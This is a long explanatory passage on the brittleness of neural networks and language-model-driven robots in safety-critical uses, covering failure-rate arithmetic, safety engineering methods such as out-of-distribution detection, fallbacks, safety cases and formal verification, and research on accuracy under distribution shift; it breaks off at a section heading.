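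Reasoning also takes time. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT in favour of letting language models operate robots, concedes that they are slow between commands. The delay hardly matters for laundry, but a car may have less than a second to respond to a child in the road. In a long chain of reasoning, an early mistake can also spoil everything after it. In the physics test, GLM made a sign error near the start of several linked problems and carried it through the rest. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole chain is right only 82% of the time.

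### People as the standard

People are brittle and biased too. Drivers do worse in fog and when they are tired, and experienced professionals overlook things they do not expect. Supporters of this view therefore say the fair test of an AI system is whether it does better than the people who would otherwise do the work. Waymo's claim that its cars improve road safety, for example, depends on how their crash rates compare with those of human drivers. Developers of diagnostic systems likewise compare their systems with doctors.

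In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

A brittle system can make fewer errors overall than a person whose accuracy is steadier. Suppose a human inspector is right on 90% of familiar cases and 80% of unfamiliar ones. If 20% of cases are unfamiliar, the inspector is wrong on 12% of all cases and the system in the worked example is wrong on 9.6%. If 40% are unfamiliar, the inspector is wrong on 14% and the system on 17.2%. The system makes fewer errors as long as less than about 29% of cases are unfamiliar, so a comparison made in one place may not hold in another.

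Averages also do not show how errors are distributed. A tired driver who misjudges a junction does not cause other drivers to make the same mistake. A fleet of cars runs the same software, so an unusual storm could cause the same failure in hundreds of them at once. But a single update can also correct all of them, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

The comparison with people is a good reason not to demand perfection of AI. It does not show that the limits are shrinking, since a system can outperform people and remain as brittle as before.

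### Robots in 2026

Robot tasks are closer to safety-critical operations than physics problems are, and the results on them are weaker. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The models practised and then attempted ten household and industrial tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, which is impressive for a model that works mainly with text, but it failed in the other 39, and the simulation carried no risk of injury.

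How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on how developers connect the two. In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves. They completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot, and newer models were better at changing their approach. Some of the apparent progress in robotics therefore comes from the whole system, including its controller, rather than from the language model alone.

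In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning images and instructions into movements. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 described a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Another model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

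The robot worked in a real factory, but it did only one task, in a setting designed for routine work. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, so it is unclear how precise the 96% success rate is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate is probably between 95% and 97%.

### Why 96% can be excellent or dangerous

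Suppose the robot handles 1,000 brackets a day and fails on 40. If a worker needs half a minute to fix each failure, they spend 20 minutes a day on fixes, and the robot has done nearly all of a tedious job. Some factories need higher reliability. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, points out that one dropped bracket can hold up an entire line, and that production managers want thousands of cycles in a row without an unhandled error. At a 96% success rate, the chance of even 100 successes in a row is under 2%.

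Suppose the same software has to stop the robot's arm whenever a worker reaches into its path, which happens 5,000 times a day across a large plant. If the software has success rate p and is used n times a day, it can be expected to fail n × (1 − p) times a day.

| Success rate | Expected failures at 5,000 uses a day |
|---|---|
| 96% | 200 a day |
| 99.9% | 5 a day |
| 99.9999% | about 2 a year |

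Most failures would do no harm, because the worker would pull back or the arm would miss. But if only one failure in 100 caused an injury, a 99.9% success rate would still mean an injury every 20 days. Limiting failures to one a year would require a failure rate of about 1 in 1.8 million, which is about 73,000 times lower than the 4% on the Mercedes lines.

Google DeepMind's robot models can detect people entering the work area and are designed to stop, but the company says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system."

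### Improvement, retries and checks

Supporters reply that a single success rate soon goes out of date because models are improving fast. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini Robotics 2.5 with an earlier model. Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Resistance to misuse improved even faster. 凤凰网 reported that in a test of harmful requests disguised as normal ones, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The failure rate was therefore 36 times lower.

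Specialists have sometimes expected too little from robots, like the roboticist who thought that inserting a key would require a sense of touch. Predictions about driverless cars, however, have been too optimistic. In 2019, Elon Musk expected a million robotaxis on the road within about a year.

If the arm-stopping function's failure rate fell tenfold every year, it would take almost five years to get from 4% to 1 in 1.8 million. If the rate halved every year, it would take 16 years. Neither rate of improvement is sure to last, because developers tend to fix common failures first, and the remaining ones are rarer and more varied.

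Proving the improvement takes time too. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1.8 million, testers need about 5.5 million trials without a failure, which would take three years at 5,000 a day. But Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 about four months after Gemini Robotics 2. Each new model may bring new failures, so testers have to start the count again unless they can show that the old results still apply. Simulation can supply trials faster, provided it reproduces the failures that matter.

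Retries help more quickly. A robot that fails on 4% of brackets can try again if it detects its failures. If the failures are independent, it will fail twice on only 0.16% of brackets. But if a quarter of the failures recur on every try, perhaps because some brackets are wedged in a corner of the bin, it will still fail on about 1% however often it tries. Retrying also cannot undo harm caused by the first failure, such as a robot arm striking someone.

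A check before the action is therefore more useful for safety. Google DeepMind compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, in which no slice stops everything but the holes rarely line up. Two detectors that each miss one person in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent. But if glare blinds both at the same time in one of every 10,000 cases, they will together miss at least one in 10,000. *Robot-Use Agents* accepts that language models may be less reliable than established robot controllers, especially in safety-critical uses, but suggests that this can be overcome.

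### What would count against the view

The claim that these limits "can be overcome" includes no date, so a supporter can answer any failure by pointing to the next model, which is the reply Woods complained of. The view can be tested only if its supporters say how much improvement they expect, on which cases and by when.

The most direct evidence against this view would be a gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases that persists as data and models grow. Testers could run the previous section's test, with unfamiliar physical situations chosen after training, on several generations of models and compare the results with those on familiar cases. If accuracy rose from 98% to 99.9% on familiar cases but stayed near 60% on unfamiliar ones, despite large increases in data and computation, scale would be improving average performance without fixing brittleness.

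Fleet records could provide another test. If broad data make new situations familiar, engineers should find fewer new kinds of failure per million miles as the data grow, even after the cars move to new cities. A steady rate would count against that claim. For simulated rare events, the test is whether cars trained on generated floods handle real floods better than cars that were not. If they do no better, the simulated training has not carried over to real floods.

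## The view that the limits can be contained by engineering

Safety engineers assume that parts will fail. Pumps, sensors and computers break down on aircraft, yet at the 2022 accident rate a person who took one commercial jet flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the 2025 National Academies report. Designers reached that level by arranging the parts so that one failure rarely kills anyone. Many engineers want to treat neural networks the same way. The textbook chapter *Safety* calls learned models fundamentally unreliable components from which engineers must still build safe systems. On this view, a network can stay brittle as long as the rest of the system stops its mistakes from hurting people.

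The best image-recognition network that the 2025 National Academies committee cited classified 97.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while safety-critical systems commonly have to keep their error rate to one in a billion. The two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million. They are not strictly comparable, because one is measured per photograph and the other usually per hour of operation, and because an ImageNet error such as confusing two dog breeds is harmless. The committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone.

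In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), specialists in dependable computing, describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They argue that attempts to make an opaque network trustworthy provide little credible assurance, so engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. This means limiting the conditions in which the system operates, detecting when it has left them, giving it a safe fallback, and setting out the whole safety argument for others to examine.

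### Setting the operating domain

Developers can avoid many unfamiliar situations by limiting the conditions in which a system operates. They might let a driverless car drive only on freeways, in daylight and good weather. In the worked example, this lowers the share of unfamiliar cases, and therefore the error rate, without changing the network.

Engineers divide a system's operating domain into scenarios, such as merging onto a freeway or turning right across a pedestrian crossing. Because ordinary training favours common cases, the 2025 National Academies committee recommended setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. Developers can make the loss function penalise failing to detect a child at a crossing far more heavily than misjudging the position of a traffic cone. A second team should set its own requirements for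 the test data, so that the first team's oversights are not repeated in the tests.

The car also has to recognise when it is leaving its domain. Satellite navigation can show whether the car is on a freeway, but judging fog may require a learned vision component, which also makes mistakes. To train a domain detector, developers try to "surround" the domain with examples of conditions outside it, such as dusk, heavier rain and roads under construction.

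Even a perfect domain detector would miss unfamiliar objects inside the domain, such as a new type of vehicle on a sunny freeway, so the car needs a way to detect those too.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it chooses an answer. In one common detector design, developers record the representations of the training images. The detector then measures how far a new image's representation is from the recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

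The weak point is the representation. According to the National Academies committee, networks are "lazy": they learn only the features their training task requires. In the pipeline drone example from the first section, a network that learned to find rust may keep information about colour and texture but discard the position of the pipe. A displaced pipe then has almost the same representation as a sound one, so the detector raises no alarm. Training on more varied images helps, but nobody can guarantee that the images vary in every way that will matter.

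The threshold developers choose determines the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose the system in the worked example handles 1,000 cases, 200 of them unfamiliar, and passes every flagged case to a fallback. The detection rates in this table are invented.

| Unfamiliar cases caught | Familiar cases wrongly flagged | Cases sent to the fallback | Wrong answers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
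| No detector | No detector | 0 | 96 |
| 50% | 1% | 108 | 56 |
| 90% | 5% | 220 | 23 |
| 99% | 30% | 438 | 12 |

Although the network is as brittle in the last row as in the first, it gives an eighth as many wrong answers. But the fallback must handle 44% of cases. A false alarm from a drone takes up a few seconds of an inspector's time, while one in a car can make it brake for no reason in front of other traffic.

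False alarms also outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar cases are rare. If only 1% of cases are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones will raise about 59 alarms in 1,000 cases, and about 50 of those alarms will be false.

Testing such a detector is difficult because developers who find an unfamiliar example usually want to train the network on it. They can hold some examples back and estimate the detector's performance from how many it catches. But the estimate assumes that future unfamiliar examples will resemble the ones held back, and the committee found that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

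### When detection cannot be learned

Theorists have studied whether better methods could remove this difficulty. They use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework for determining whether a method, given enough examples, will very probably come close to the best possible result. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) identifies a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable, and proves that in several settings no method can learn it.

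For example, if a leak under tar looks exactly like sound pipe to the camera, no detector can distinguish them. If the training data contain only familiar images, two detectors can agree on all of those images but disagree on everything else, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

Fang and colleagues point out that some of their theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, so detection may still be feasible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turned several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learning. Instead of requiring one number of examples to be enough for every problem of a given type (uniform learning), they let the number depend on the problem (non-uniform learning). This is less encouraging for safety engineers than for theorists, because an engineer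 may not know which problem the system faces and so cannot tell when the data are sufficient. The results favour detectors for a narrow domain, where engineers can partly predict what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

### Falling back

A detector is useful only if the system can respond safely to an alarm. The mildest response is to be more careful. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down to get a better view, or leave a wide margin if the object looks able to move.

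Physics can be used to calculate a safe speed for an automated car. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it travels 10 metres before braking and 40 while braking. If its sensors detect obstacles only 40 metres away in fog, it cannot stop in time and must slow to about 63 km/h. The calculation is the same whether the obstacle is a car, a cow or something that appeared in no training image, provided a sensor such as lidar detects a solid object.

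Another response is to switch to a simpler controller when necessary. A learned program might fly a drone efficiently in gusty wind while a basic autopilot, which engineers understand completely, stands by. A monitor continually calculates whether the autopilot could still recover from the drone's present position and speed, and hands over control before recovery becomes impossible. The learned program can then behave unpredictably within those bounds. This design depends on correct readings, so it protects against bad decisions better than against bad perception.

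Some systems cannot easily reach a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over can also cause harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Many designs rely on a human operator as the fallback, but people are often slow to take over from automation that usually works.

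### Arguing the whole in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around such arguments. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led its initial drafting. Developers start with a broad claim, such as that the pipeline drone will miss no more than one leak in 10,000. They divide it into narrower claims about the camera, the network, the detector and the inspectors, until each claim is narrow enough to support with tests or analysis.

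The steps between claims can hide weak assumptions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) therefore recommends deductive steps, in which the conclusion must be true if the claims below it are. Suppose the drone's detector caught 99% of the unfamiliar images that developers had held back. This does not prove that it will catch 99% in use. To make the step deductive, the developers must add the claim that the held-back images are representative of future ones, and readers can then see that no evidence supports it.

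A safety case can reveal a gap without filling it, and it can give false comfort. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although the type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. UL 4600 is meant to guard against this with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions hold in use. If the drone's case assumes one unfamiliar stretch of pipe in 1,000 and the records show one in 100, the argument has failed even if no leak has gone unnoticed.

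### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range, whereas a test covers one input at a time. It works on neural networks because many of their units, or neurons, follow a simple rule: output the input if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Call this rule R. A tiny network with two neurons might compute

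y = R(x) − R(x − 1).

To prove that y never exceeds 1, a verifier checks each combination of neurons being on or off. Here, y is 0 when x is 0 or less, equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and is 1 when x is more than 1. These three cases cover infinitely many inputs, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, so checking a large network becomes unmanageable unless the verifier can rule out most combinations early.

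The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers compressed its original table of advice, which took up about 2 gigabytes, into 45 small neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes in the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove that 42 of the networks never advise "no action" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found a case, which testing could easily have missed, where one network violated a different property.

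The proof assumes the five numbers are correct, so it gives no protection if a sensor reports the wrong distance. It also covers only the properties people wrote down, and it does not show that a turn will prevent a collision if the other pilot turns the same way.

Networks that process camera images are much harder to verify. Nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", so researchers usually prove something weaker, for example that small changes in pixel brightness do not alter the label. Such a proof does not cover the larger changes caused by fog or snow. The National Academies committee reported that the leading verification methods had been demonstrated on small image collections and were orders of magnitude behind the perception models then in use. It considered meaningful guarantees for general-purpose models infeasible with existing methods. Its report reflects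 knowledge as of the end of 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since. For now, proof is most useful for the small parts of a system, such as a monitor or a backup controller.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Where proof is impossible, engineers have to rely partly on counting failures. Suppose a system has a constant chance p of failing in each mile and drives n miles without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

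(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. In aviation, showing with the same confidence that catastrophic failures happen no more than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without one, or more than 300 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

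Passing the test is also unlikely unless the cars are much safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. After a single death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Proving that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if their death rate were 20% lower, testers would need to drive them 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it. They also noted that the human rate changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. A car confined to certain roads should be compared with people driving on the same roads, where the rate may be quite different.

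Splitting a safety target between a learned controller and a separate guard makes it easier to test. Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the guard misses one in 100,000 of those failures. Together they would fail once in a billion hours. Supporting the first figure takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, and supporting the second takes about 300,000 successful trials of the guard. Both are far more practical than the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to test the combined rate directly. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the controller does. That assumption can easily be wrong, as it was when the same glare blinded both detectors in the previous section.

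### Software updates and other kinds of evidence

The 3/n rule holds only if the chance of failure stays the same, and a software update can change it. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives a new version every month, no version is driven more than 10 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Miles driven on earlier versions count only if engineers can rule out new failures. This is difficult with a neural network, because retraining it to recognise one new object can change its output for others.

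One reply is to count events that happen more often than deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figures include 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so showing that a car matches human drivers takes 3.9 million injury-free miles or 1.6 million crash-free ones. Showing a 20% lower crash rate would take 65 million miles, and Waymo's fleet has since driven further than that. But minor crashes are good evidence about deaths only if the two rates fall together. A car that never bumps into anything while parking could still fail to detect a motorcyclist at high speed. People also fail to report many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

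Testers can also use simulation to study rare events. If children run into the road once in a million miles and the car fails to avoid one in 10,000 of them, it will hit a child once in 10 billion miles. Testers can support the one-in-10,000 figure by running about 30,000 simulated trials without a failure. The result depends on a realistic simulator and a good estimate of how often children run into the road.

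Bayesian methods combine test results with what engineers believed beforehand, so an optimistic starting belief can produce an overly optimistic answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference, for driverless cars. Engineers state only the limited belief that their evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with that belief.

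Suppose that design reviews and other tests make engineers 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case consistent with that belief, they need about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. If they start out only 50% confident, they need about 300 million. The method therefore reduces the mileage needed only when there is good evidence from other sources, and the paper acknowledges that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of getting that evidence.

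### Standards and regulators

The car industry's main functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A brittle network may have no such malfunction, because it works exactly as its training made it. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities. ISO/PAS 8800, added in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

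Aviation regulators are addressing AI in stages. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 it began consulting on its first proposed AI rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2024 roadmap, separated "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. This distinction affects the arithmetic above because a system that changes every day can't build up a track record.

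The National Academies committee observed that the FAA usually becomes involved early in development, whereas the US road-safety regulator more often does so near the end. The committee wanted manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to find the problems after accidents. Most sectors already require tests and recertification after a change, but the committee expected that these rules would need to be expanded for models that developers retrain often.

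General-purpose models fit this framework least well because their operating domain is hard to define. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that checking these models' output may require more AI, though they note that ordinary software can check some tasks. A program can verify that a proposed route avoids closed roads, whichever model suggested it, but no simple program can verify a diagnosis.

### Cases that nobody listed

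The main objection to this view is that every step relies on foresight. Engineers write the scenarios, decide how the training images should vary and choose the surprises used to test the detector. Cummings argued that developers cannot collect examples of situations they have not thought of, and they cannot design safeguards for those situations either.

Engineers reply that they need a list of harms, which is much shorter than a list of causes. A car can avoid most collisions by not driving into anything solid. That rule covers the overturned trailer in Marcus's example, even if no engineer imagined one. It does not cover a flooded underpass, because water is not solid.

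For the remaining surprises, the National Academies committee recommended an "outer loop". The system detects something new and responds cautiously, and engineers then collect data on it, retrain the network and, if necessary, change how the vehicle plans its path. Koopman argued in 2018 that how well this works depends on how the surprises are distributed. Suppose a car meets one surprise every 10,000 miles, and every kind of surprise is equally likely. If there are only ten kinds, each will turn up about ten times in a million miles, and engineers can fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, the car will meet only about 100 of them in that distance, and fixing all of those will reduce the rate of surprises by only 0.1%.

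Engineers can tell these situations apart without knowing what the missing cases are. They can use a method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, which estimates how often new kinds will appear by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven. With ten common kinds, almost none will have appeared only once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 rare kinds, nearly all of the 100 will have appeared only once, which gives an estimate of one new kind every 10,000 miles. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so engineers have to start again when the cars move to a new city.

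If surprises stay that frequent, safety depends on how the car handles each one the first time it occurs. At one surprise every 10,000 miles, the car would match the death rate of human driving only if no more than about one surprise in 9,000 led to a death.

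## Does performance hold up in unfamiliar conditions and with poor sensor data?

In the first section's worked example, accuracy falls from 98% on familiar cases to 60% on unfamiliar ones. Cummings and Marcus expect such gaps to last, while supporters of scaling expect them to close. Researchers have measured such drops many times, first with photographs and later with cars on test tracks.

### What theory guarantees

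Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how far error can rise when conditions change. For a system that answers yes or no, and leaving aside a correction for limited samples, the limit is

error in use ≤ error in training conditions + ½d + λ.

The term ½d measures how much the two sets of conditions differ. Any two rules that the system could have learned disagree on some share of cases in training conditions and on some share in use, and ½d is the largest gap between those shares for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two sets of conditions that any single rule can achieve.

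Suppose a drone learns to find leaks by day and then works at night. Two possible rules for spotting leaks disagree on 1% of daytime images and 31% of night-time ones, and no other pair has a larger gap, so ½d is 0.30. The rule with the lowest combined error is wrong on 1% of daytime images and 2% of night-time ones, so λ is 0.03. If the drone's error rate is 2% by day, its error rate at night is at most 2% + 30% + 3% = 35%.

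The proof compares the drone's rule with the best single rule. At night, the drone can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their disagreement at night exceeds that by day by at most ½d. By day, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

The result is only a ceiling, so the drone's real error rate at night might be 3%. The ceiling can also be too high to be useful. Developers can estimate the distance between two sets of conditions by training a second program to tell their images apart, which requires no labels. But a flexible network can separate day from night almost perfectly, which puts ½d near 1 and the ceiling near 100%, even if the leak detector works well in the dark.

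The correction for limited samples is also a problem because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is. With a VC dimension of one million, the correction would be about 0.8 even with a billion images from each set of conditions. Modern networks can have a far higher VC dimension.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes *λ* as a term that developers cannot estimate, because they would need the right answers for cases in the new conditions. In a concept shift, such as the regulator's new corrosion threshold in the first section, no rule can be right both before and after the change, so *λ* is large and more data from the old conditions will not help. For situations that nobody has anticipated, developers do not even have the unlabelled images they would need to estimate *d*. The theory therefore explains why error can rise, but developers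 need experiments to measure how much it rises.

### Familiar objects in odd poses

On perceptual limitations, the National Academies committee cited an experiment that used computer graphics. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) made pictures from detailed 3D models of 30 objects found on roads, including 20 vehicles. They tested these on Inception-v3, a Google network that was right on about 77% of ImageNet photographs. The network recognised 83% of the pictures that showed objects from ordinary viewpoints, so the pictures' artificial look was not a serious obstacle.

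The team then placed the objects at random angles, positions and distances. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Changing the lighting made little difference. Tilting an object by about 8 degrees was sometimes enough to make the network misclassify it. Two other networks trained on ImageNet also misclassified nearly all the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, and an object detector trained on a different image collection got 75.5% of them wrong.

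The 3% figure exaggerates the danger on roads. Random placement produces many views that a driver would rarely see, such as a distant bus from below, and the researchers did not measure how well people do across the same range. More troubling, the network still did poorly on different objects of the same kinds after they added odd poses of the 30 objects to its training data. For example, training on pictures of one overturned bus did not teach it to recognise another. Cummings had this difficulty in mind when she objected to fixing failures one at a time.

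In 2024 Netta Ollikka and colleagues compared how well people and newer models recognized objects in unusual poses. People did very well, and most of the models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, did much worse, but Gemini 1.5 held up well. When people saw each picture only briefly, their accuracy fell to the models' level, which suggests that people need extra time to work out a strange view. Gemini's result is evidence that learned systems can handle unusual poses, but Google does not publish Gemini's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how many such poses it included.

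### A rebuilt test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied a much smaller change than a random pose. They built a new ImageNet test by repeating the original procedure, trying to match the original test. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and paid workers to check them under the original instructions. They then ran existing models on 10,000 of the new pictures.

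Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When models were scored on whether the right answer was among their top five guesses, the drop equalled about five years of progress.

The team concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. When it kept only the easiest candidates, the original scores came back almost exactly, so a small difference in how people filtered the photographs had lowered the models' scores by more than ten points. The results did not fit another possible explanation, that developers had tuned their models to the old test over the years. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the longest to tune them. Those models lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

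In 2020, Vaishaal Shankar, who had worked on the rebuilt test, and colleagues trained five people to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The five were as accurate on the rebuilt test as on the original, while every model was less accurate on the rebuilt one.

Recht and colleagues also found that one line described nearly all the models:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

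The line predicts a drop of 11.4 points for a model that scores 80% on the old test and 10.3 points for one that scores 90%. Better models lost less, as supporters of scale would expect, but at this rate the gap between old and new test scores would close very slowly.

### Snow and fog added to photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested networks on ImageNet photographs damaged in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The damage included the grainy noise of a dark scene, the blur of a moving camera, and snow, frost and fog. Developers were not supposed to train on the damaged pictures, so that the test would measure how well networks coped with damage they had not been trained on.

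ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, made fewer errors than AlexNet, but its advantage shrank in bad weather. It made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs, 66% as many in fog, 75% in frost and 78% in snow.

A network can become more accurate without becoming less brittle. Suppose fog raises one network's error rate from 40% to 75% and another's from 24% to 60%. The second network makes fewer errors in both conditions, but fog adds 36 points to its error rate, compared with 35 for the first. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured both the total error rate and this rise, and found that the rise barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

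They did find methods that reduced the damage, but earlier studies they reviewed had shown that training a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for other kinds. They also used software to add fog and snow to finished photographs, so their pictures leave out other effects of real snow, which can stick to the lens, hide the road markings and change how other drivers behave.

Human vision was the model for the benchmark, because snow and blur rarely confuse people. People's advantage has since narrowed. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with 90 people who gave about 85,000 answers on distorted pictures. The best networks, which were trained on very large collections of images, beat people on most of the picture sets. But people saw each picture for only a fraction of a second, so a driver who has time to look again may do better than they did.

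### Accuracy on the line

The changes in these experiments were artificial or accidental. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS, a collection of datasets with changes that arise in real use, such as wildlife cameras at new sites, satellite images from later years and lymph-node slides from a new hospital. A standard network trained to detect tumours correctly classified about 93% of slide images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only about 70% of those from another hospital.

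*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models before and after such changes. A model's accuracy in familiar conditions closely predicted its accuracy in new ones, both on the satellite and wildlife images and on variants of ImageNet. This pattern held across different network designs, settings, amounts of training data and training times.

This correlation helps developers who cannot test in the new conditions, because they can pick the model that does best in the old ones. It is also discouraging, because design changes expected to add robustness mostly moved models along the same line. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the tissue slides, so a hospital has less reason to trust a ranking of models made elsewhere.

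Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can even reverse when the training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant details. For example, if an inspector has labelled a leaking pipe as sound, a flexible network can fit that wrong label by using a detail of the photograph, such as a smudge on the lens. As long as smudges are rare, this does little harm, and the network may score very well. If a new camera smudges more often, the same network can do worse than a simpler one that never fitted the error. Shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer only in the training data, can also reverse the correlation.

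Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error for a simple type of model. Inspectors and doctors make labelling mistakes in most collections of real cases, so developers of safety-critical systems cannot assume that the favourable pattern will hold.

### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift, a model that merely moves along the line has not become unusually robust. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness:

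effective robustness = accuracy under shift − the accuracy that the line predicts.

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, provides a good example. It learned from 400 million pictures and their captions, gathered from the internet. Without training on ImageNet's own examples, it was right on 76.2% of the original test photographs. ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, had the same score. For both, the line from the rebuilt test predicts

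1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%.

ResNet-101 scored 64.3% on the rebuilt test, almost exactly as predicted, and CLIP scored 70.1%. CLIP's effective robustness was therefore 5.7 points, and ResNet-101's was about zero. The difference was much larger on black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of objects, where CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 scored 25.2%.

A model with high effective robustness can be less safe than a model with none, because safety depends on the errors that remain. A model that scores 60% on the original test and 52% on the rebuilt one beats the line's prediction of 46.4% by 5.6 points, which is nearly as high as CLIP's effective robustness. But an ordinary model that scores 80% on the original test should reach 68.6% on the rebuilt one with no effective robustness. Effective robustness is therefore more useful for explaining where an improvement came from than for choosing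 a system.

### Had the training data already covered the test?

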